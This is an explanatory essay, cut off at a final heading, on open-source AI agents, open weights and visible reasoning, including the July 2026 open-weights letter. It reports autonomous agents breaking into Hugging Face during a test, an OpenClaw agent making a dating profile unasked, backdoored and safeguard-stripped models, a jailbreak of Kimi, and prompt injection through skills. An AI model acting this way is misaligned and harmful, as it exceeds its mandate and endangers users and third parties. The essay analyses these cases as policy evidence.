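# Open-source AI agents with visible reasoning: benefits, limits and who should build systems near the frontier

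## The parts of an AI agent and what it means to open each

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message, while an agent can also edit files, run programs, fill in web forms or update customer records, and it keeps working until the task is done or something stops it. Software development is one of the main uses.

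Developers differ over how much of an agent the public should be able to see. Some publish the program around the model, some publish the model itself, some show users the reasoning text that the model writes as it works, and many do none of these. People who favour openness argue that it lets outsiders check, repair and adapt systems that only the companies selling them would otherwise control. Critics reply that nobody can recall a model after its release. A broader disagreement about who should build the most capable systems underlies this debate. The word "open" is too imprecise for these arguments because an agent has several parts, and opening one does not open the others.

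### One bug, step by step

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes Ark, a coding agent written in 1,471 lines of Python, small enough for a student to read from end to end. He tested it on ten tasks in the code of a toy online shop. One task was to fix an off-by-one error in how the shop splits its catalogue into pages, which Ark did in 18 seconds with six tool calls. Valente reports the number of calls and their usual order but prints no transcript, so the details of the steps below are illustrative.

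The task is a short bug report that does not name the faulty file. Suppose the bug is that page one of the catalogue leaves out the first products. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. It copies the shop's code into a temporary folder and assembles a prompt from 33 lines of standing instructions (the system prompt), the bug report, any house rules for the project and a record of the steps so far, which is still empty.

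The harness sends the prompt to the model, in this case gpt-5.4-mini on OpenAI's servers. Software there turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It then computes the reply one token at a time from the tokens so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. The weights don't change during the run.

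Ark only accepts replies in a fixed form, with a thought, an action and the input for that action. In the first reply, the thought might be that the files are still unknown, and the action a request to list them. The thought is a very short reasoning trace, the raw text that a model writes before its answer or next action. (Many researchers call it the chain of thought.) The action names a tool, which is a function that the harness runs for the model. Ark has five tools: listing a folder, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests and finishing. The harness checks the form of the reply, runs the tool and stores the result, so the model never operates the computer directly.

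The loop then repeats. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness rebuilds the prompt each time, adding a summary of the work so far and the last four steps in full. The second and third replies are requests for the catalogue code and its tests. One line of the code computes the start of a page as page × size instead of (page − 1) × size, so page one shows the products that belong on page two. The fourth reply returns "finish" and a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The harness checks the patch, shows it to the user, waits for approval, applies it and runs the tests.

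A plain-text file now holds every request and reply, along with the user's approval. It includes the action log, which records an agent's commands, tool calls and their results. Ark also keeps its reasoning in this file, which commercial products often do not. The record is useful even when a run looks successful. On another of the ten tasks, Ark wrote a patch that passed every test Ark could see but failed a hidden one, because the shop's code raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no identifier. Someone told only that the tests had passed would have missed that error.

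*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that "an agent is a model plus a harness." (Some writers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing as "harness.") The paper examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses, ranging from about 100 lines to around a million, and divides each into the same seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of several agents, and the way users add extensions. The harness does much to determine how an agent behaves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools are available, what context the model receives and when the loop ends, while the model stays the same. A safety test of the model alone therefore leaves part of the agent untested.

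### What an outsider can do with each part

| Part that the developer publishes | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Read the instructions, tools and permission rules; change them; connect another model | The model, and any instructions that the provider's server adds |
| Weights | Run the model privately; inspect its internal activations; retrain it for new purposes | The data and code behind the weights |
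| Weights, training code and detailed information on the data | Reproduce the model approximately, given enough computing power; look for the origin of a behaviour in the training | An exact copy, where some of the data cannot circulate |
| Reasoning trace of a run | Read what the model wrote before each action and compare it with the action | Proof that the text reflects the computation |
| Action log of a run | Audit which commands ran, in what order and with what result | The reasons for those commands |

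Researchers have already learned from reading harness code. Earlier studies recorded what agents did without examining the code that determined why. They also compared agents that ran on different models, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the model or from the program around it. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the code of thirteen open-source coding agents. Aider gives its model no tools to call, since the user does the navigating, while Moatless Tools defines 37 classes of action. Rombaut left out Anthropic's Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the source. Barbaste and colleagues included it, but they had to rely on a snapshot of the code that was in circulation.

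The public code of an agent's harness may not show everything the model receives, as with OpenAI's Codex command-line agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), published on OpenAI's behalf, explains how the agent works. Anyone can read how Codex builds its request and can point it at a different server that follows the same protocol. But when the request goes to OpenAI, the company's server arranges the final prompt and controls the system message at its start. When a conversation grows too long, the server also sends back a compressed version, part of which is encrypted.

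Open weights give users more independence, at least in principle. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it without sending data to a vendor, and can keep using it after the vendor stops supporting it. Valente started with two open-weight Qwen models on his own machine. They often broke the required reply format and wrote unreliable patches, and he switched to gpt-5.4-mini. Those Qwen models were small, with up to 30 billion parameters (individual weights). Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and few private users own the hardware to run it, even though they have permission.

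Retraining an agent requires examples as well as weights. The examples are usually recorded runs, including the agent's actions, tool results and reasoning. *SERA* (2026) calls these records trajectories and describes them as the training data for coding agents. A developer who publishes detailed records so that others can scrutinize an agent therefore also gives other developers training data.

Auditing a particular run, for example to find out why an agent deleted a database, requires the log of that run. The harness and the weights show only what the agent could do. Running it again may not reveal what it did, since the same prompt can produce different replies. (Valente ran each of his tasks once and warns that the results may vary.)

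### Open-weight and open-source

A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its developer withholds everything else. "Open-source" is a stricter term. In ordinary software, it means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and that they receive the source code, because that is the form in which a programmer would make changes. This definition fits a harness, which is ordinary software; Ark, for example, has the permissive MIT licence. It fits models less well because, although people can modify a model by training its weights further, they can learn very little from the weights about how the model was made.

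The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It keeps the four freedoms and requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under this definition, developers who release only the weights cannot call them "open source weights".

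Most well-known downloadable models fail the test. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, lists Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as non-compliant, and OLMo as one example of open-source AI. Llama's licence forbids some uses and Meta has not disclosed where the training data came from, but Meta has called the model open source, a practice critics call "openwashing".

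Other critics think the definition is too weak because it lets developers describe the data without releasing it. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model exactly or search the data for the source of odd behaviour. Defenders say a stricter rule would exclude whole fields, such as medicine, where hospitals cannot put patients' records online. OSPO Alliance's slides contain the line "We want medical Open Source AI". The initiative's own wording is inconsistent on this point. The definition requires a description of all the data, plus lists of what is public or for sale and where to get it. But an explanatory page, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, includes "all legally shareable data" among the things a person needs to modify a system.

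Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* reports a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are the training data, the code for training and running it, and the parameters. People disagree about which of these a developer must release to call the system open source. For agents, the label can also mislead, because people readily call a product an open-source agent when its harness is open but the model behind it is closed.

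### Four tiers of access to reasoning

Reasoning can also be more or less open. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four tiers of access, in order of closeness to the model's computation:

1. Internal computation: the activations inside the model (the intermediate numbers it produces while running) and the causal pathways through them.
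2. The raw reasoning trace, as the model generated it.
3. A processed trace, which a provider has summarised, filtered or compressed and shows in place of the raw one. A provider's "thinking summary" belongs here.
4. A user-facing explanation, written for an interface or a report.

Each move down the list can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge how sure the model was. It may also sound more coherent than the original or contain claims that the original does not support. A user-facing explanation can be even less faithful if clarity, company policy or persuasion takes priority over accuracy. These effects are plausible, but Li and colleagues argue for them without measuring them, as their experiments cover only the first two tiers.

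Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has access to its activations and raw trace. With a closed model, the provider chooses what to show. Bolin gives an example from Codex in which the agent is about to read a project's README file. The user receives a short summary of the reasoning and a block of encrypted text that OpenAI's server can decrypt but the user cannot. The command that Codex ran appears just below in plain text. The user therefore has third-tier access to the reasoning but a complete record of the commands run on the machine. The tiers do not cover this action log because the harness can keep it whatever the provider does with the reasoning.

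Even second-tier access does not show whether the trace is faithful (whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer) or whether a monitor can use it to predict anything useful.

### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful count of how open the agents people use are. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates that were found mainly by putting research queries to language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited oversight, pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle varied tasks. It also needed some mark of importance, such as 10,000 searches, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had signed certain safety commitments. It had to be a public, general-purpose product that people without engineering skills could use. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications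 with tools, five work mainly through a browser or device, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, using public documents and demonstrations. They ran no tests of their own. Seven researchers did the annotation, each covering certain categories of field for all the agents, and another annotator reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

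Twenty-three of the agents were fully closed. The other seven had an open framework or harness: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. Ten of the 30 gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether anyone could monitor an individual run. These figures cover what users see of their own runs, so an outside researcher can use a trace only if the user shares it.

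Agents differ more in their harnesses than in their underlying models. Staufer and colleagues write in their introduction that nearly all the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. In their detailed findings, they say only that a majority do, and that Chinese developers run their own models. Nine agents let users choose among providers, which makes it easier to leave one of the three companies, though often only for another. An agent developer who wanted to depend on none of them would need a model that is at least frontier-adjacent, meaning months, not years, behind the most capable models. Whether the best open-weight models meet that standard depends on how one measures the lag.

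Safety information was the thinnest part of the record. Eight of the 45 fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents. The share of empty entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. An empty entry means that the annotators found no public information by 31 December 2025. The developer may have run tests and not published the results, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The figures also reflect the choice of agents, because the index leaves out coding-only products and internal company tools and favours large developers.

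The fullest and most consistent safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft rather than from the open projects. Claude Code, which is closed source, was the only agent of the 30 with public information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, which gives away the weights of its Kimi models, tied with Manus for last place with one field out of eight. Size probably explains a good part of this, since a large company can pay people to write such documents and has regulators and business customers asking for them. The fields also record only whether a developer disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was adequate or correct. Still, an outsider cannot learn from a published harness or a set of weights what tests the developer ran before release. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports on that product's risks and testing.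 One of the four was Codex, whose harness is also open.

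## The case for publishing agent code and model weights

The best-known argument for publishing an agent comes from open-source software, where strangers who can read a program sometimes find mistakes that its authors missed. The programmer Eric Raymond put it in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Publishing a system permits outsiders to inspect it.
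2. Competent people do inspect it.
3. They report and repair what they find.
4. The repairs reach the copies that people use.

The argument needs all four, because a flaw remains if nobody looks for it or if nobody installs the repair. Heartbleed and the xz backdoor are good tests of the argument because both were serious security failures in open-source software.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

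Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send the server a short message and its stated length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL never checked that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the site's private encryption key. The fix was a few lines of code that discard any message whose stated length exceeds its real one.

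The faulty OpenSSL code went into a public release in March 2012, after a reviewer had approved it. Nobody reported the bug until 2014, when a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. Few people had been checking the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although companies worth billions depended on it. The developers released a fix on 7 April 2014, the day the bug became public. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014), which used scans of the web, found that the most popular sites installed the fix within days. Almost two months later, about 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable.

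For years one volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches, while other accounts pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the online repository, where people normally read the code.

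Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He was measuring performance, not reviewing xz, but he could trace the delay into the library and compare the package with the repository. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, and the Linux distributions that had picked up the bad versions withdrew them within days. Most were test editions, so few production servers had the backdoor.

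People repaired both flaws quickly once they knew about them, but inspection was much less effective at finding them. Thousands of competent people could have read the OpenSSL code over two years, and apparently each assumed that somebody else had. With xz, even a careful reader of the repository would have missed the script. Jia Tan also got in because the project accepted help from strangers, but a company can publish its harness and still refuse every outside patch.

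Neither case has a closed-source equivalent to compare it with, so the two can't show whether openness made the software safer overall. Closed programs also contain bugs that last for years. The xz case does support a narrower claim, that publishing code gives someone who suspects a problem the means to investigate it. Freund would have had far less to examine if a closed program had slowed his logins.

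### Reading a harness and testing a model

The inspection argument applies to a harness about as well as it applied to OpenSSL. A reader can check whether the agent asks before it deletes a file, which folders it may write to, and where it sends the user's data. A harness also includes standing instructions in plain English, which someone who can't program can judge. A student can read all of Ark, but nobody will read every line of a million-line harness. A reviewer would have to go straight to the permission rules and hope that no other code bypasses them.

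The xz case also suggests checking that the program people install matches the published source. Even if it does, someone reading the source can't see what the company's server adds to the prompt, as happens with Codex.

Reading the code can't show how people use the controls, either. According to Mozilla's summary of its *State of Open Source AI* report, users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. A reviewer might be reassured that a harness asks permission before each command, even if most users approve the requests without reading them.

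Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, argues that safety depends on permissions, logs and guardrails as well as on the model. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* adds that open harnesses make these controls easier for defenders to inspect and improve. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, goes further in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He points out that two developers could build a scam-call operation and a nurse-advice line on the same open model, and argues that the harness makes "the actual decisions". That overstates the harness's role, because it determines what the model can reach but the model still chooses among the available actions. His point is still a good reason to give open harnesses more attention than they get in the public argument over weights.

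Weights can't be read the way code can. An engineer who suspects a harness of leaking passwords can search its code for the places that handle them, but the weights contain nothing comparable to search for. Inspecting a model therefore means running it on many inputs and seeing what it does. Outsiders can do some of this with a closed model, but with the weights they can test as often as they like, on a version that doesn't change between tests.

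Such testing may miss a flaw that someone has hidden on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can plant a secret trigger in it that no practical test of inputs and outputs will find. For some simple kinds of network, examining the weights doesn't reveal the trigger either. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, concern classifiers rather than agents, and do not show that anybody has done this to a real product. Still, they mean we can't assume that public weights are clean because somebody would have noticed a backdoor. Freund traced a symptom back through source code to its cause. The equivalent for a model would be to trace odd behaviour back to the training data, which most open-weight developers withhold.

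Repairs are harder as well. A developer can't fix a model by correcting a line and has to train it further, which may change unrelated behaviour. The new weights then have to reach everyone who downloaded the old ones, including people who have built modified versions, and the developer can't force them to switch. Closed models do better at getting repairs to users, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer on the same day, although it can also make changes that its customers don't want.

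The inspection argument is therefore strong for harnesses, as long as somebody pays people to read them. It is much weaker for weights, where the case for publishing depends more on research, defence and independence from suppliers.

### Research inside the model

Much research on how models work is impossible without the weights. In probing, a common method, a researcher runs the model on many examples, records the activations at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether a statement is true. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about that property. Probing alone does not show that the model uses this information, so to test that, the researcher changes the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes.

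Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this approach to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. The result was a direction in the space of activations. When they removed that direction as the model ran, it stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The effect appeared in 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. A researcher who could only send text to a closed model and read the replies could not have done the experiment. (It also amounts to a recipe for removing a model's safeguards.)

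One objection is that companies with closed models have their own researchers and could let selected outsiders study the models. But the company then decides who gets access and for which questions, and it can end the arrangement. Another laboratory can't repeat the work unless the company admits it too. A harder objection is that results on open models may not carry over to more capable closed ones. Still, many of the basic questions, including how refusal works, don't require the newest model. The research argument therefore supports publishing last year's model nearly as well as this year's, but gives much less reason to publish the most capable model in existence.

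### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

The defence argument is that people who protect computer systems need strong models that they control. Its best example so far comes from Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models and datasets. In July 2026 autonomous agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's and had come from an internal test.

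The intruders had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through it, work out the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. The work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They say they finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the attackers' data and the stolen credentials mentioned in it never left the company.

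Other accounts fit this one. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact. In a longer technical report on 27 July, Hugging Face named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company as saying that these models "refused a large part of that work". This is slightly milder than the first account, which suggests that the closed models were no use at all.

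Hugging Face has an interest in the popularity of open models, and it did not publish a comparison of GLM-5.2's analysis with any other. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before an emergency, but it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises defenders who rely on a commercial model to try it on real malicious material before they need it, and to keep a local or open-weight model as well.

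Providers could instead verify security teams in advance and lift the safeguards for them. That would have prevented the blocked requests if Hugging Face had signed up beforehand, but the credentials would still have left the company. Open weights help only defenders who have the hardware and staff to run them, and Hugging Face has unusually good access to both. A commenter on its post reasonably asked whether a much smaller model would be useful to a company without that kind of hardware.

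It is also unclear from this case whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The models used in the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, and their own developer was running them. Hugging Face did not know this when it complained that usage policies had bound it and not the intruder. It supposed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Withholding weights from the public would not have prevented this attack, but it might prevent others, since anyone can download GLM-5.2, including attackers.

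### Freedom from a supplier

A business that builds on a closed agent depends on one company, which may raise the price, forbid a use or retire the model. A government can also force the company to take a model offline. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The US government then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A customer who had built a product on Fable had to wait or switch models, but would not have lost access if the product had run on downloaded weights.

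This freedom covers only models that are already out, and a developer can stop publishing new ones at any time. A government can also forbid businesses to use a model they have downloaded, as American officials were considering for Chinese models in July 2026. Krikorian adds that a customer with open weights can still be trapped by a closed harness. He compares such customers to farmers who owned their tractors while the manufacturer kept control of the software inside. He advises developers to build on open harnesses, store an agent's accumulated memory in a format that other products can read, and keep a second model ready. A second model protects them against a supplier's withdrawal even if their main model is closed.

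It is hard to establish how many people have taken up this freedom. Krikorian writes that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the money. These figures come from a report by Mozilla, which makes open-source software and campaigns for it. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, says that the report draws on a survey of developers and on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running AI models, according to an MIT Sloan article about research by Nagle and Yue, and Nagle says that it attracts customers who are more willing to use open models. Even on OpenRouter, closed models accounted for close to 80% of usage from May to September 2025. The Open Source Initiative, which is as keen on openness as Mozilla, puts the open share at 20% in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*,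 where it discusses the Mozilla report.

The "third of the world's AI work" is probably a share of traffic on OpenRouter, a small marketplace friendly to open models. The true figure could be lower, but OpenRouter's data leave out people who run open models on their own hardware, and nobody seems to have counted them.

Mozilla's other headline number, a 3% performance gap between open models and the best closed ones, needs similar care. Carey notes that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the most demanding test of agents in the report, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. That is the relevant comparison for someone choosing a model to run an agent. The developer survey, which SlashData ran with Mozilla, also shows more interest in open models than commitment to them. Among developers who were adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of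 those using open models had put them into production, against 63% for closed models.

### The open letter of 24 July 2026

A public letter brought these arguments together. In mid-July 2026, press reports suggested that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 American startups wrote to the government to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, a group of much larger companies published another letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it.

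The signatories make four main claims for open weights:

- Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems.
- Competition increases among model developers, and also among the makers of chips, cloud services and applications.
- Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single provider.
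- Many more people can test models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders get tools comparable to those of attackers.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights on release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models are not safe by default either, since outsiders can break into them or may not notice when they malfunction. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

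The claims about access and customer control are the strongest because they follow almost directly from being able to download a model. The safety claim relies on the history of open-source software, but weights are not source code. The letter gives no cases or measurements to support the safety claim. It doesn't mention Hugging Face's disclosure, which was eight days old by then and would have been an obvious example.

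The number of signatories rose so quickly that any count needs a date. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 on 24 July, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land reported 77 in its article on Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Willison 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft more than 270 on 3 August.

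Most of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers to run the models. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten charge customers for hosting them. Cline, Replit and other makers of coding agents build models into their products, so cheaper models lower their costs. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in startups that can't afford to train a large model. A few signatories, such as the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI, are non-profits. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the long list of signatories is better evidence that many businesses want cheap models than that open weights are safe. OpenAI and Google, which still sell mostly closed models, could also sign easily because the letter doesn't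 commit anyone to publishing anything.

### Anthropic's refusal and Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. Several critics attribute this to money. The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an obvious interest, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has held much the same view for years. Krikorian, who disagrees with him, recalls that Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path".

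In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denies that the company has ever called for a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using them would be pointless, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because it is very hard to keep safeguards on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

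Instead of a ban, he proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they are no more disinterested than the letter. The third would also apply to Anthropic.

Amodei accepts the letter's points about access and customer control, and its point about competition for at least some uses. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and they never said outright that defenders gain more than attackers. But their case against restrictions depends on something close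 to that, so his objection still applies.

The disagreement is about whether defence can keep up with attack, which probably depends on the field. In computer security, a defender who finds a hole can often close it within hours, and a good model speeds up the search. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case, as it did with the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Hugging Face's experience is evidence only about computer security, and mostly about cleaning up after an attack.

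Amodei would settle the question for each model by testing it before release. This timing makes sense for open weights because the developer can't recall them afterward. Krikorian objects that the companies releasing the strongest open weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are mostly outside the US government's reach, so an American rule would miss the models it was meant for. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would need to agree to it. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

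## The risks of releasing agents that cannot be recalled

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known about them and could not have banned them. How much this loss of control counts against a particular release depends on what the model can do and what attackers can already get elsewhere.

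### What a developer loses on release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, block individual users, watch for misuse and fix the safeguards. After it publishes the weights, it can still do all this on its own service, but not on copies that other people run.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains why a recall would fail. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model, but it can't revoke the copies that people already have and can share. Restricting who can download the weights doesn't help much either. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, but within weeks anyone could find a copy online.

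Developers also can't see what people do with a copy. Very large models are a partial exception, because most users need a hosting company to run them. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers could arrange some monitoring with companies that specialise in hosting models. An attacker could avoid this monitoring by renting general-purpose servers.

Safeguards are probably the easiest control to lose. People with the weights can remove a model's refusals, often in minutes and for free. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests from an imaginary terrorist to more than 130 models. Open and closed models scored about the same on refusals, but every model stripped of its safeguards failed. One small Llama model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. In September 2026, Hugging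 Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

Tech Against Terrorism measured whether a model produced what the user asked for, but did not check whether anyone could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models. The study shows that stripped models are common and easy to get, but not that they have caused much harm.

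People can also bypass a model's safeguards through conversation, without changing the weights. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the story. Even if Moonshot fixed the model, the fix would not reach the copies on other people's computers.

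People who get a model from somewhere other than its developer also risk getting a copy that somebody has altered. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex harness and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes this test alongside joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter in favour of open weights. The two firms advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test a model's behaviour, since testing can't establish that a file is the one the developer published.

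### OpenClaw and the risks of a public harness

Publishing a harness carries different risks, and OpenClaw is the best-known example. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and works with whichever model the user connects. It needs access to the user's email, calendar, messages and similar data to be useful. By March 2026, people had made 47,700 copies of its code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software.

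OpenClaw's security record in 2026 was poor. Like other agents, it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page and the model treats them as the user's. Users can add "skills", folders of instructions for particular tasks, many of them written by other people. When Cisco's security researchers tested one, it sent data to outsiders without the user's knowledge, and they found that the public collection of skills lacked adequate vetting. In February a student discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening matches without being asked. One of the project's maintainers warned that people who couldn't use a command line shouldn't run OpenClaw. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

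Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made OpenClaw easier to install but not much safer. The Register, a technology news site, found that it stored passwords unencrypted. The sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, was also off by default.

Most of these faults would be just as bad in a closed product. Prompt injection works because models confuse data with instructions, and a closed product can also have unsafe defaults. Publishing the code let outsiders examine the defaults and gave users alternatives such as NanoClaw, which isolates the agent more strictly. OpenClaw's record is therefore mainly evidence against giving an agent broad permissions, and weaker evidence about whether to publish code. OpenClaw also mostly harms the people who install it and those whose messages it can read, whereas a model that writes attacks can harm people who have never used an AI agent.

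Old copies of a harness are as hard to recall as old copies of a model, but withholding a harness's code would prevent much less than withholding a model. A competent programmer can write a basic harness in a few weeks (Ark has 1,471 lines), while training a capable model takes a lot of money and computing power. If someone connects OpenClaw to a closed model, the provider can still block the account. The provider loses that control when the user connects an open-weight model instead, as some Chinese developers have done with DeepSeek's.

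### Marginal risk

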